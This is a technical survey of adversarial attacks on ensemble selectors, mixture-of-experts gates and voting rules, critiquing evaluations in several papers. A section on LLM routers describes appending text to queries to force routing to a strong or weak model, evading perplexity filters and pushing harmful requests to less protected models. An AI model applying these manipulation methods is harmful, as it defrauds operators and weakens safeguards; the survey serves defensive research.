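In *Dynamic ensemble selection based on Deep Neural Network Uncertainty Estimation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023) try to make confidence more trustworthy. The ten members of their ensemble share the weights of one large network. Each multiplies these weights by its own small set of factors, and a term in the training loss pushes the factors of different members apart.

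An ordinary classifier outputs one list of class probabilities. Each of these members instead outputs positive numbers α₁ to α_N, one for each class, which define a Dirichlet distribution over lists of class probabilities. If all the numbers are 1, every list is equally likely and the output favours no class. A large number for one class concentrates the distribution on lists that favour that class. The selector measures the spread of each distribution by its differential entropy and returns the answer of the member with the lowest entropy.

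Suppose there are two classes and the first is correct. Member A outputs (10, 1) and member B outputs (1, 20). A's expected probability for the correct class is 10/11, or 91%, and B's for the wrong class is 20/21, or 95%. Their differential entropies are −1.40 and −2.05, so the selector picks B. The measure has the same weakness as ordinary confidence if an attacker can make a member produce large numbers for a wrong class. Qin and colleagues try to prevent this by also training on PGD examples, with a term that pushes each member's uncertainty on the altered picture away from its uncertainty on the original.

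The first test of the defence used transfer attacks on CIFAR-10. The attacker made examples that fooled four networks of other designs together. The table gives accuracy in per cent and, in the last row, the average number of members that were right. MIM is an iterative attack that adds momentum to its steps, and DIM also transforms the image at random before computing each gradient.

| Rule | No attack | PGD, 8/255 | MIM, 8/255 | MIM, 16/255 | DIM, 8/255 |
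|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least uncertain member | 90.00 | 74.42 | 67.92 | 44.08 | 79.01 |
| All ten, combined by uncertainty | 86.32 | 70.70 | 66.04 | 43.88 | 78.65 |
| Plain average of all ten | 83.42 | 67.71 | 58.43 | 21.69 | 80.21 |
| Five random members | 67.69 | 30.81 | 28.51 | 21.58 | 35.26 |
| Members right, out of ten | 6.52 | 1.68 | 1.54 | 1.27 | 1.77 |

These results are good evidence for the second premise. Under PGD, drawing one member at random would have given an accuracy of about 17%, the members' average, while the selector reached 74.42%.

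Selection may account for only part of the result, because a plain average reached 67.71%. With so few members right, the wrong ones must usually have had low confidence or disagreed with each other. One or two members may also have been much more robust than the rest. Always using the best single member might have done nearly as well, but Qin and colleagues don't compare it with the selector.

In the white-box test, the attacker knew all the parameters and ran each attack against the average output of the ten members. The next table compares adversarial training alone with two versions of the defence, one built from an ordinary network and one from an adversarially trained network.

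| Defence | No attack | PGD, 8/255 | C&W, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 73.75 | 40.51 | 41.10 | 14.71 |
| Average of three such networks | 74.84 | 48.09 | 48.40 | 22.75 |
| Selection, ordinary base | 90.00 | 0.75 | 3.74 | 0.45 |
| Selection, adversarially trained base | 85.11 | 37.36 | 35.11 | 43.32 |

With the ordinary base, PGD at 8/255 reduced accuracy to 0.75%. An average of 0.05 members out of ten were still right per picture, so at least one was right on at most about 5% of the pictures, and even a perfect selector could not have exceeded that accuracy. The first premise had failed, and the attacker did not need to mislead the selector.

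The adversarially trained version is more robust, but at 8/255 it is still worse than a single adversarially trained network. At 16/255 it seems to do much better than the single network, with 43.32% accuracy under PGD, but this is higher than its own 37.36% at 8/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the perturbation limit, because a higher limit still allows every smaller perturbation. The attack must therefore have missed many adversarial examples at 16/255. Qin and colleagues noticed a similar rise in their transfer tests and call it an advantage of uncertainty-based selection, because larger perturbations may make the uncertainty estimates more useful, but the rise is at least as likely to be a sign of gradient masking.

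### Whether selection hides the members

Qin and colleagues argue that because the ensemble member that answers changes from image to image, an attacker has trouble finding the right gradient and must treat the ensemble as a black box. They describe an attacker who knows all the parameters as an extreme case.

But this selector's choice depends only on the picture and the parameters, so an attacker who has the parameters can run it and see which member will answer. The attacker faces a single fixed function, with no random draw to average over. An attacker without the parameters is limited to black-box attacks, as they would be against any other secret model. Qin and colleagues partly concede this when they write that changing members affects how hard the gradient is to find, not how robust each member is.

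Their white-box attack is also not the strongest available, because it targets the average output, which never answers a query. An adaptive attacker could choose one member j and look for a perturbation that minimises

mⱼ(x + δ) + λ · max(0, Hⱼ(x + δ) − min over i ≠ j of Hᵢ(x + δ))

Here mⱼ is member j's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class, so mⱼ is negative when the member is wrong. Hⱼ is the member's uncertainty, measured as entropy, and λ sets the weight of the second term, which falls to zero when j is the least uncertain member. Both terms have usable gradients because entropy is a smooth function of the members' outputs. The attacker can repeat the search for each of the ten members and needs to succeed only once.

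The attack might not succeed often against the adversarially trained version, but it would test the third premise directly. Qin and colleagues did not run such an attack.

### A trained classifier that picks the defence

The selector can also be a model trained to choose members, like the learned gates and language model routers of more recent systems. *DYNAMITE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) uses a trained selector for intrusion detection, where attackers disguise malicious network traffic as harmless. Its members are models protected by nine defences, including added noise, feature squeezing and several kinds of adversarial training.

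The researchers altered the traffic data with six attacks at four strengths, which gave 24 datasets. They ran the data altered at strength ε = 0.1 through all nine defences and labelled each sample with the defence that performed best. They then trained a classifier made of decision trees to predict this label from the traffic features, and tested it on the other three strengths.

The table gives mean F1 scores in per cent, averaged over the classes. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are genuine with the share of intrusions detected. The oracle uses the best defence for each dataset.

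| | UNSW-NB15 traffic | WUSTL-IIoT traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 38.10 | 32.28 |
| Random defence | 61.60 | 49.89 |
| Best single defence | 69.59 | 58.52 |
| DYNAMITE | 77.49 | 66.73 |
| Oracle | 79.20 | 75.23 |

DYNAMITE gains about eight points over the best single defence on both datasets. It takes less than a millisecond per sample because only the chosen defence runs, while the oracle takes more than 20 milliseconds.

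Chen and colleagues' headline figure is a 65.8% improvement over the best single defence. This is the mean of the relative gains against the six attacks on WUSTL-IIoT, and almost all of it comes from the DeepFool attack, where the score rose from 5.61 to 25.37. The mean gain against the other five is about 8.5%. Even the oracle scores only 27.91 against DeepFool, so none of the nine defences works well against it.

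The test gives limited evidence of how well DYNAMITE chooses defences for individual inputs. Its score is an average of the defences' F1 scores, weighted by how many samples the selector sends to each. If these are the defences' scores on a whole dataset, as seems likely, the result shows whether the selector recognises the type of attack, but not whether the chosen defence classified its samples correctly. The researchers also applied every attack to the same original records, so the selector may have trained on weaker or stronger versions of its own test samples.

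None of the attacks targeted the selector. All nine defences received the same altered data, and the selector was trained and tested on the same six attacks. A real attacker could alter the traffic until the selector chose a defence that the altered traffic evades. An attacker can train a smooth substitute for decision trees or search by trial and error, even though the trees have no useful gradients.

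### VisionDES: neighbours and a second signal

InfoLab-SKKU's *VisionDES*, by Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues, applies the nearest-neighbour method to image classifiers. The KDD data-mining conference accepted it in 2026. A network called DINO turns each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures have similar lists. The system finds the seven labelled pictures whose lists are closest to the input's, scores each member on those pictures, and selects members with KNORA-Union, KNORA-Eliminate or a third rule for neighbourhoods that contain several classes.

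Local accuracy can't show that a perturbation has fooled a member, so VisionDES adds a second signal. Each member also has an internal representation of every picture, in its second-to-last layer. The system measures how similar the member's representation of the input is to its average representation of the seven neighbours. The weight of member i is

wᵢ = α · cᵢ + (1 − α) · sᵢ

where cᵢ is its local accuracy, sᵢ is this similarity, and α (here a mixing factor) depends on how much each signal varies between members. In one example, PGD against a member called ViT reduced its similarity from 0.847 to 0.062. If its local accuracy is 1 and α is 0.5, its weight falls from 0.92 to 0.53. The drop comes entirely from the similarity, and the fooled member still has more than half its former influence.

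Most published tests vary how many of the six members the attacker targets. When PGD targeted five of the six on ImageNet, at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 (about 13/255), VisionDES kept 51.72% accuracy. The next best method, which selects members by uncertainty, kept 39.45%, and averaging the members' probabilities kept 26.24%. This test makes the first premise easier to satisfy because the attack leaves out one member, whereas a white-box attacker would target all six. When a C&W attack did target all six, VisionDES kept 81.55%, compared with 64.8% for the next best method, but the C&W examples may again have stopped just past the decision boundary.

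InfoLab-SKKU describes no attack on the selector itself. DINO's representations hardly changed under the perturbations: those of the original and altered pictures had a cosine similarity of at least 0.990, where 1 means no change in direction. However, those perturbations were generated using other networks. DINO's parameters are public, so an attacker could include it among the targets.

Suppose the attacker alters a picture of a cat so that DINO places it among dogs and some of the members also classify it as a dog. The seven neighbours are now dogs. The fooled members represent the input much as they represent these neighbours, so their similarity is high. The members that still classify it as a cat have a low similarity and lose weight, so the measure meant to expose the fooled members would favour them instead. Whether a small perturbation can achieve all this at once is an open question,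 which could be tested by attacking DINO and the members together.

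## Attacks on learned gates and routers

DYNAMITE trained a selector to choose among nine finished defences. In a mixture of experts, designers usually train the selector, called a gate or router, together with the members, called experts, as parts of one network. The usual aim is to increase capacity rather than security. The network runs only a few of its experts for each input, so it can grow without needing much more computation per input.

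The gate is often a single layer. It holds a learned vector sᵢ for each expert, scores expert i by the product sᵢ · x, and turns the scores into weights:

pᵢ(x) = exp(sᵢ · x) / Σ exp(sⱼ · x)

The layer runs the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by that expert's weight. If three experts score 2, 1 and 0 and k is 2, the third does not run. Some designs then compute the weights from the chosen experts' scores alone, which gives 0.73 and 0.27 in this example.

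### What happens at the switching point

Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, first analyse a smooth mixture, in which every expert runs. They bound its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. One part of the bound comes from the experts and the other from the gate. With two experts that each output a single number, the gate's part is

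p₁ p₂ · |f₁(x) − f₂(x)| · ‖s₁ − s₂‖

Suppose expert 1 gives the right class a score of 0.9, expert 2 gives it 0.1, and ‖s₁ − s₂‖ is 10. Where the gate weights the experts equally, this part is 0.25 × 0.8 × 10 = 2, so a small step in the worst direction changes the score by about twice the step's length. Where the gate gives expert 1 a weight of 0.99, it falls to 0.08. If the weights are equal but the experts nearly agree, with scores of 0.9 and 0.85, it is 0.125. A mixture is therefore fragile where the gate is undecided and the experts disagree.

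A sparse gate with k = 1 makes this worse. When its preference for expert 1 drops from 0.501 to 0.499, the score jumps from 0.9 to 0.1, however small the step. As with other all-or-nothing selectors, the gradient does not reflect the switch, so PGD can miss an adversarial example just across the boundary.

One argument in favour of mixtures is that an expert that handles only part of the data may have a simpler job, so its output can vary less sharply. Puigcerver and colleagues prove this for linear experts with fixed routing. If each expert's data lie in a subspace orthogonal to the others, the experts' Lipschitz constants can be smaller than a single model's by a factor of √E, where E is the number of experts. The advantage shrinks when the experts' data overlap, and it can reverse.

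### Vision mixtures that change experts and stay accurate

To see which effect is stronger in practice, Puigcerver and colleagues compared an ordinary vision transformer, ViT-B/32, with a mixture called V-MoE-B/32. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them together. In every second block of V-MoE, a gate picks 2 of 32 experts for each patch. The researchers trained both models on about 300 million images and then on ImageNet.

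On unaltered ImageNet pictures, the transformer's error rate was 19.3% and the mixture's was 17.8%. Under PGD with 40 steps, the mixture still had a lower error rate over a wide range of perturbation limits. The same was true after adversarial training at 8/255, although that raised the error rates on unaltered pictures to 51.7% for the transformer and 49.8% for the mixture. The mixture had a slight advantage in this comparison because it uses 12.4 billion operations per image, against the transformer's 8.9 billion. However, a dense transformer large enough to roughly match the mixture's performance needs 17.9 billion.

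The attacks changed which experts the gates chose. For each patch, the researchers calculated the overlap by dividing the number of experts chosen both before and after the attack by the number chosen at either time. The rate of change was 1 minus the average overlap. If a gate picks experts 3 and 17 before the attack and 3 and 8 after it, the rate for that patch is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. In the earliest mixture layer, the rate reached about 0.2 under PGD and about 0.5 under AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size and here took 100 steps. If every affected patch kept one of its two experts, these rates would mean that about 30% of patches were affected under PGD and about 75% under AutoPGD.

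Even so, AutoPGD was only slightly more damaging than PGD, and the mixture kept its advantage. Puigcerver and colleagues infer that experts on either side of a switching point give similar outputs, which would keep the gate's part of the bound small. That is plausible, but both attacks followed gradients that contain no information about what an unselected expert would do. The changes of expert these attacks happened to cause did little harm, but an attack that searched for harmful changes might find some.

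One attack targeted how the gates distribute patches among the experts. Each expert can process only a limited number of patches, so it may ignore some if too many arrive. The attack added the training penalty for unbalanced loads to its objective, but this gave the attacker no significant advantage.

### Convolutional mixtures, where gates and experts have to be trained in turn

*Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports less success with ordinary adversarial training. In its design, each expert is a subset of a convolutional layer's channels. By default, every mixture layer has two experts, each with half the channels, and a gate that picks one of them. The gates' choices across the layers form a path through the network.

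Chen and colleagues adversarially trained only the gates of a conventionally trained ResNet-18 mixture, which raised its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 37.64%. They then counted attacks on the gates separately from attacks on the prediction. Under a 50-step PGD attack, every gate kept its original choice on 76.27% of the test images, but the mixture still misclassified more than half of those. The attacker had usually fooled the experts along the original path and didn't need to change it, which is unsurprising because the experts had no adversarial training.

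When the researchers then trained the experts, overall accuracy rose, but the gates changed their choices more often. A gate learns to be stable with one set of experts, and updating the experts undoes some of that stability. Their method, AdvMoE, therefore alternates between training the gates on adversarial examples with the experts held fixed and training the experts on new adversarial examples with the gates held fixed.

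The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

| | ResNet-18, PGD | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WRN-28-10, PGD | WRN-28-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 50.13 | 44.72 | 51.75 | 45.13 |
| Half-width network | 48.12 | 42.24 | 50.66 | 44.14 |
| Mixture, ordinary adversarial training | 45.57 | 40.42 | 46.73 | 41.11 |
| Mixture, AdvMoE | 51.83 | 45.13 | 55.73 | 45.89 |

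With ordinary adversarial training, the mixture does worse than a network the size of one of its paths, so the gates are a handicap, which AdvMoE removes. AdvMoE leads the full network by up to four points under PGD but by less than one point under AutoAttack, so its main benefit is efficiency, since the mixtures need about 30% as many operations. The result also depends on the architecture. With DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the full network reached 44.52% under PGD and AdvMoE only 39.97%.

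Gates seem to matter less in vision transformers than in convolutional networks. On ImageNet, AdvMoE scored 45.93% with a transformer mixture, only 1.3 points more than the training recipe of Puigcerver and colleagues, but with ResNet-18 it gained almost eight points over ordinary adversarial training. One possible reason is that a V-MoE gate routes one patch at a time, and a 384-pixel picture has 144 patches, so a single bad choice has little effect. In the convolutional design, one changed choice replaces the channels that process the whole picture.

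### Whether the experts are weaker than the gate

*Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025), by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, tests three attacks on a model whose gate chooses one of four complete networks. These are ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10 and small vision transformers for Tiny ImageNet. Zhang, Xu and colleagues computed the attack on the experts as if the gate still saw the original picture, and the attack on the gate as if the experts still saw the original. The third attack targeted the whole model. For each attack, they gave the altered picture to both the gate and the experts and measured accuracy.

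These are the results for conventionally trained mixtures, in per cent. The limit was 8/255 for CIFAR-10, where accuracy without an attack was 92.14%, and 2/255 for Tiny ImageNet, where it was 82.05%.

| | Attack on whole model | Attack on experts | Attack on gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 52.54 | 3.11 | 54.67 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 14.25 | 2.95 | 55.20 |
| Tiny ImageNet, PGD | 34.53 | 29.21 | 59.00 |
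| Tiny ImageNet, AutoAttack | 14.24 | 26.11 | 58.95 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the experts are much more vulnerable than the gate. The first row also shows that their whole-model attack failed. An attacker on the whole model can use the perturbation made against the experts, so the mixture's true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at most 3%, not 52.54%. A likely cause of the failure is the gate's hard choice of one expert. The researchers repeated the whole-model attack using a smooth substitute that averages all four experts by their gate weights, but accuracy fell only to 46.02%, still 43 points above that bound.

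The gate's figures are less certain than the experts', because gradient masking could also explain why accuracy stayed above 50% under the gate attack. That accuracy is exactly the same, 54.67%, in the published results of the smooth test, which suggests that only the whole-model attack changed. The test also doesn't fully separate the gate from the experts, because a perturbation aimed at the gate also reaches the experts and may fool them by accident.

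Still, these results and those of Chen and colleagues both show that an attacker often doesn't need to change the gate's choice, because the chosen expert is easy enough to fool. This reflects the weakness of undefended experts more than the behaviour of gates. Once the experts are robust, switching to a weaker one becomes more valuable to the attacker. In one run of ordinary adversarial training, robust accuracy dropped by more than 10 points between the 80th and 90th passes through the data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the gate sending altered pictures to experts that had received too little robust training.

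The proposed defence, RT-ER, trains the mixture on adversarial examples and adds a penalty when the gate's second-choice expert answers differently on the altered image and the original. That expert should then also be robust if an attack makes the gate choose it. On CIFAR-10, RT-ER had 69.09% accuracy under PGD, compared with 53.74% for ordinary adversarial training and 58.67% for AdvMoE. Under AutoAttack, RT-ER's accuracy was almost 15 points lower, at 54.36%, but it kept most of its lead over AdvMoE, which fell to 44.17%.

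The "dual model" adds a second, conventionally trained mixture to recover accuracy on ordinary pictures. It returns 0.3 times the conventional mixture's output plus 0.7 times the robust one's. After joint training, it classified 92.29% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and 54.55% under AutoAttack. But perturbations made against the conventional mixture alone reduced the dual model's accuracy to 45.55%, so its robust accuracy can be no higher than that.

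### A gate that looks for disagreement

A gate could also learn to send attacked inputs to experts that the attack has not fooled. *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (Feng, Ma and Dai, 2025) tried this on graphs, such as networks of scientific papers linked by citations. A graph neural network classifies each paper, or node, using information from the nodes linked to it. An attacker can add or delete links, insert fake nodes, or plant a backdoor in the training data that makes the model give a chosen label to any node with a certain pattern attached.

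The first test used an ordinary graph mixture with 48 experts. On a large citation network, the backdoor succeeded less than 20% of the time against about a fifth of the experts, so some experts were usually still right. But the gate sent fewer than 20% of the attacked nodes to these resistant experts.

The RGMoE system changes how both the experts and the gate are trained. A penalty in training makes the experts rely on different neighbours, so a planted pattern is less likely to influence all of them. RGMoE then measures how much the experts disagree about each node and treats nodes with unusually high disagreement as possibly attacked. For these nodes, it trains the gate towards the experts' average prediction instead of the given label, which the attacker may have chosen. This makes the gate rely less on experts that have learned the backdoor.

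The next table shows the success rate (%) of a backdoor attack called DPGBA. In the second row, the system picks experts at random instead of using the trained gate.

| | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 77.78 | 82.20 | 77.34 | 97.56 |
| Varied experts, random choice | 61.19 | 25.25 | 76.09 | 2.00 |
| New gate, no penalty for similar experts | 75.41 | 82.00 | 6.31 | 90.87 |
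| Both | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The gate's contribution varied widely between datasets. On OGB-Arxiv, choosing at random among diverse experts alone reduced the attack's success rate to 2%, while on Flickr the gate accounted for most of the reduction. RGMoE helped much less against attacks that changed links. When an attacker altered 10% of the links in OGB-Arxiv, RGMoE was 39.94% accurate and an ordinary graph network was 34.52% accurate. On Cora, two existing defences did better than RGMoE against the same attack.

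The attacks Feng and colleagues used all predate RGMoE, so none was designed against its gate. The method relies on disagreement between experts, just as uncertainty-based selectors rely on confidence. An attacker who knows this could look for a pattern that influences most experts in the same way. Disagreement would then stay low, and the method would not flag the attacked nodes.

### Routers between language models

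Some services use a router to choose between whole language models. A small classifier gives each query x a score S(x), which estimates how much the query needs an expensive model. If S(x) is below a threshold τ, a cheap "weak" model answers, and otherwise an expensive "strong" one does. Operators set τ so that only a certain share of normal queries reaches the strong model. One commercial router service claims savings of up to 98%.

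Similar experts protect a vision mixture because switching between them changes little. LLM routers lack this protection because they choose between models that differ in price and ability by design. An attacker may also want to change which model answers rather than cause a wrong answer. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) describes one possible attacker who wants strong-model answers at the lower price an application charges, and another who wants to increase the application's costs. Both can make large changes to the query, as long as the answer remains useful.

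Shafran and colleagues found that adding a short piece of text to a query made routers send it to the strong model with high probability. The same text worked for different queries. The attack succeeded whether the attacker had full access to the router or could only practise on a different one, and it also worked on commercial services. The added text did not reduce the quality of the strong model's answers.

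If the strong model costs 20 times as much as the weak one and normally receives 10% of the queries, the average query costs 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 times the weak model's price. An attacker whose queries all reach the strong model costs the operator 20 times the weak model's price per query, about seven times the average. This ratio is larger for routers that normally save more.

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured existing attacks on four open-source routers, with thresholds that normally sent half of the queries to each model. Forcing queries to the strong model was the easiest goal. Against a router built on a fine-tuned language model, it succeeded 100% of the time on nearly all the benchmarks.

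An attacker who can alter another person's query in transit can also try to push it to the weak model. The possible damage depends on how much worse the weak model performs. On 100 school mathematics problems, the strong model (GPT-4o) scored 58 and the weak one (Mixtral-8x7B) scored 14, so forcing every query to the weak model would remove most of the system's ability on such problems. On 100 multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the scores were 73 and 60. A manipulated router may also pass a harmful request to a less protected model, so safeguards have to cover every model the router can choose.

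### Detecting manipulated queries

The text that Shafran and colleagues first added to queries had unusually high perplexity, meaning that a language model would assign it a very low probability. A filter could therefore separate the altered queries from normal ones. But when the attacker knew about the filter and also aimed for low perplexity, the altered queries passed the filter and still reached the strong model.

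RerouteGuard uses a trained detector instead. It pairs each new query with several known normal ones, predicts for each pair whether the two queries are of the same kind, and takes a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues report that it detected 100% of existing rerouting attacks, with an average false-positive rate below 2.5% across four benchmarks.

A false-alarm rate near 2.5% could still be a nuisance where attacks are rare. If one query in 1,000 is an attack, the detector would raise about 25 false alarms per attack, so blocking every flagged query would mostly affect honest users.

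RerouteGuard's 100% detection rate applies to attacks that existed before the detector. It does not show how RerouteGuard would perform against an attacker who searches for a query that misleads both the router and the detector, as the attackers did with the perplexity filter. The detector may have the same kind of weakness as the router, since it is also a classifier that reads the attacker's text.

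Shafran and colleagues also discuss looking for users whose queries reach the strong model unusually often. This check is harder to evade by rewording a query, because the attacker's goal is to reach the strong model. If a router normally sends half of all queries to the strong model, the chance that 20 independent, typical queries all go there is about one in a million. However, a user who only asks hard questions would show the same pattern, and an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts.

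## Voting rules that depend on the votes or the input

A router picks a model before any model has answered, whereas a voting rule uses answers that the members have already given. The operator has to run every member, but can then use their answers to decide how much each one counts.

The common voting rules use different information from each member, and the kind of information used limits how much damage one fooled member can do. In the table, M is the number of members.

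| Rule | What each member contributes | The most that one fooled member can change |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Its top class | One vote |
| Confidence-weighted vote | Its top class, weighted by its confidence | One vote, at up to full weight |
| Averaged probabilities | A probability for every class | Each class's average, by at most 1/M |
| Averaged raw scores | An unlimited score for every class | The whole result |
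| Robust aggregation | A score for every class, but the rule ignores extreme scores | Which of the other members' scores counts |
| Run-off | Its top class, then its choice between the two leading classes | One vote in each round |

Papers often say "majority vote" when the winner only needs more votes than any other class, which is strictly a plurality.

### Averaging is already a weighted vote

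Suppose there are two classes, "yes" and "no", and member i gives "yes" the probability pᵢ. The average favours "yes" when it is above 1/2, which is the same as

Σ (2pᵢ − 1) > 0

Each term is positive if the member votes "yes" and negative if it votes "no", and its size is |2pᵢ − 1|. Averaging probabilities is therefore a vote in which a member with 60% confidence has a weight of 0.2 and one with 95% confidence has a weight of 0.9. These weights change with the input, even though the operator gives every member the same fixed weight of 1/M.

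Averaging logits, the raw scores that a network's softmax function converts to probabilities, gives confident members even more influence. With two classes, each member's weight becomes the absolute value of ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), which has no upper limit. Suppose one member is wrong with a confidence of 0.999 and the others are right with a confidence of 0.6. Outweighing the wrong member takes two right members if each vote is weighted by confidence, five if the rule averages probabilities, and 18 if it averages logits.

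Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, tested both kinds of averaging on four networks for CIFAR-10. They trained the four as a single model, on adversarial examples made against the averaged probabilities. Under their strongest attack, with a limit of 8/255, this ensemble was 49.7% accurate. When the members were attacked alone, the best was 43.9% accurate and the worst 23.7%. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that members may be more confident on the images where they are robust, so that averaging gives them more weight on those images.

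They were more concerned that softmax might hide the gradient, because a member's probabilities barely change with the input once the member is almost certain of its answer. They therefore removed softmax and averaged the raw scores of the same four networks, which gave a robust accuracy of 48.7%. The small difference suggests that softmax was not hiding much of the gradient from the attack. It doesn't show whether confidence weighting helps, because averaging raw scores also gives confident members more weight. A plain vote of the same networks would be a better comparison.

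How an ensemble's members are trained seems to matter more than how their votes are weighted. Grefenstette and colleagues also tried a gate with input-dependent weights, and it performed about as well as the plain average. But two networks trained together kept 52% accuracy after 500 steps of PGD, while two networks trained separately and then averaged kept 47%, as did a single network with as many parameters as the pair.

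### Why a hard vote has no useful gradient

In a majority vote, each member gives one whole vote to its top class. A tiny change to a picture usually leaves every member's top class unchanged, so the vote count stays the same and its gradient is zero. At the few points where a member changes its vote, the count jumps and has no gradient. PGD applied directly to the count would therefore have no direction to move in.

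This is gradient masking, because the adversarial examples still exist. The members' scores have useful gradients, which a white-box attacker can use to fool enough members to change the result (two of three when there are two classes).

A vote can still work better than a sum. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) combined three networks adversarially trained with different loss functions (the standard one, TRADES and MART). Adding up their raw scores gave a robust accuracy of 51.9% on CIFAR-10, below the MART network's 54.86% on its own. On the pictures altered to fool the sum, the TRADES and MART networks were still about 66% accurate, but the standard network was only 48.8% accurate. The attack had usually fooled just one network, whose high scores for the wrong class decided the sum, but in a vote the other two would have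 outvoted it.

### Four attacks on a majority vote

Devvrit and colleagues then looked for the best way to attack the vote. The existing method was to attack the sum of the members' scores and hope that the resulting examples also fooled the vote. They proposed three alternatives:

- The weakest-member attack finds the members that are still right, picks the one that gives the true class the lowest probability, and takes one small step against it. It repeats this until most members are wrong or the steps run out.
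- The summed-objective attack computes a separate attack loss for each member and follows the gradient of the total.
- The majority attack targets only as many members as it needs to fool. For three members, it tries each of the three pairs.

The existing method, which attacks the summed model, can fail by continuing to attack a member that is already wrong. A member's margin is its score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class, so a negative margin means an error. Suppose three members have margins of 2, 2 and −9, and the class the third wrongly predicts is the runner-up for the other two. The margins add up to −5, so the summed model is already wrong, but the vote is still right by two to one. The attack on the sum can keep raising its loss by pushing the third margin from −9 to −20, which does not change the vote. The weakest-member attack instead targets one of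 the two members that are still right. ARC has a similar advantage over averaged PGD because it attacks the members one at a time.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of three voting ensembles on CIFAR-10, with a limit of about 8/255. The summed-score and weakest-member rows are directly comparable because both attacks used AutoAttack. The other two attacks used PGD with the C&W loss.

| Attack | Three TRADES networks | Two TRADES, one standard | TRADES, MART and standard |
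|---|---|---|---|
| Summed scores | 58.85 | 64.95 | 65.22 |
| Summed objectives | 58.60 | 60.46 | 61.26 |
| Each pair in turn | 58.28 | 58.83 | 60.59 |
| Weakest member | 54.90 | 56.03 | 57.32 |

The most varied ensemble seems to be more than six points better than three TRADES networks under the summed-score attack, but its lead is only 2.4 points under the weakest-member attack. Most of the apparent benefit of variety therefore came from using the summed-score attack, which works poorly against varied members.

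The remaining benefit is modest. Devvrit and colleagues tried all 35 ways of choosing three members from seven kinds of network, and the best vote was 59.84% accurate under the weakest-member attack. The strongest single network was 57.6% accurate, so tripling the computation gained about two percentage points. Without that network in the pool, the best vote gained about four points over the best remaining member. These gains may be slightly too high, because the researchers report the lowest accuracy under any one attack instead of using the stricter measure, which counts an image as robust only if it withstands every attack.

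### EMPIR: a vote of three precisions

EMPIR combines three networks that differ in numerical precision. In the CIFAR-10 version, one has full precision, one stores its weights in 4 bits and its internal signals in 2, and one uses 2 bits for both. Two bits allow only four values. The hope is that a perturbation tuned to fine numerical detail will not fool all three, so the majority will still be right.

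Tramèr and colleagues tried what they considered the simplest possible attack. They averaged the three networks' class probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the result, using an existing approximation to get gradients through the rounding. They knew that this loss did not match the vote, because an attacker needs to fool only two of the three networks, and they planned to improve it if necessary. They did not need to, because the attack cut accuracy to 1.5% at a perturbation limit of 0.031, or about 8/255. EMPIR's designers had reported 13.5% accuracy after 40 steps of a gradient attack at a limit of 0.1, which is more than three times as large.

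The same kind of attack worked poorly on Devvrit and colleagues' varied ensemble, probably because its members were individually robust. EMPIR's members were weak enough that one perturbation almost always fooled at least two of them, so the choice of loss hardly mattered.

The arithmetic of a voting rule sometimes hides the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues also examined an ensemble based on error-correcting codes, where each network answers a yes-or-no question about the picture and the system returns the class whose pattern of answers is closest. Its designers reported 57% accuracy at a limit of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5, even though an attacker can turn any picture grey at the higher limit. The implementation mapped each network's output to the range from 0 to 1 and then took logarithms twice, which made the gradients numerically unstable. An attack that skipped these operations and used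 a different loss reduced accuracy to below 20%. Trying each wrong class as a target, with several restarts, reduced it to below 5%.

### CrossMax: ignoring the highest bidder

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes a defence that uses a voting rule called CrossMax, designed to stop one very confident member from deciding the result. The idea comes from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by exaggerating. Under adaptive attacks, the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 61.8% to about 11%.

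CrossMax has three steps:

1. Subtract each member's highest score from all of its scores, so that its top class gets 0 and the rest are negative.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any member now gives it.
3. Take the median of each class's scores across the members, and return the class with the highest median.

In this example, the scores are for cat, dog and fox, in that order, and an attacker has fooled member C.

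| Member | Raw scores | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 3, 1 | 0, −2, −4 | 0, −2, 0 |
| B | 4, 3, −2 | 0, −1, −6 | 0, −1, −2 |
| C | 1, 20, 2 | −19, 0, −18 | −19, 0, −14 |

The raw scores add up to 10 for cat, 26 for dog and 1 for fox, so a sum or a mean would return dog. The medians after step 2 are 0, −1 and −2, so CrossMax returns cat. When the members are layers of one network, Fort and Lakshminarayanan use the third-highest score instead of the median, because early layers are less accurate than late ones.

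A plain majority vote would also return cat here. If more than half of the members put the same class first, that class gets a score of 0 from each of those members after step 1, and step 2 does not change those zeros. The class's median score is then 0, the highest possible value. Barring exact ties, the median version of CrossMax can therefore differ from a majority vote only when no class has a majority.

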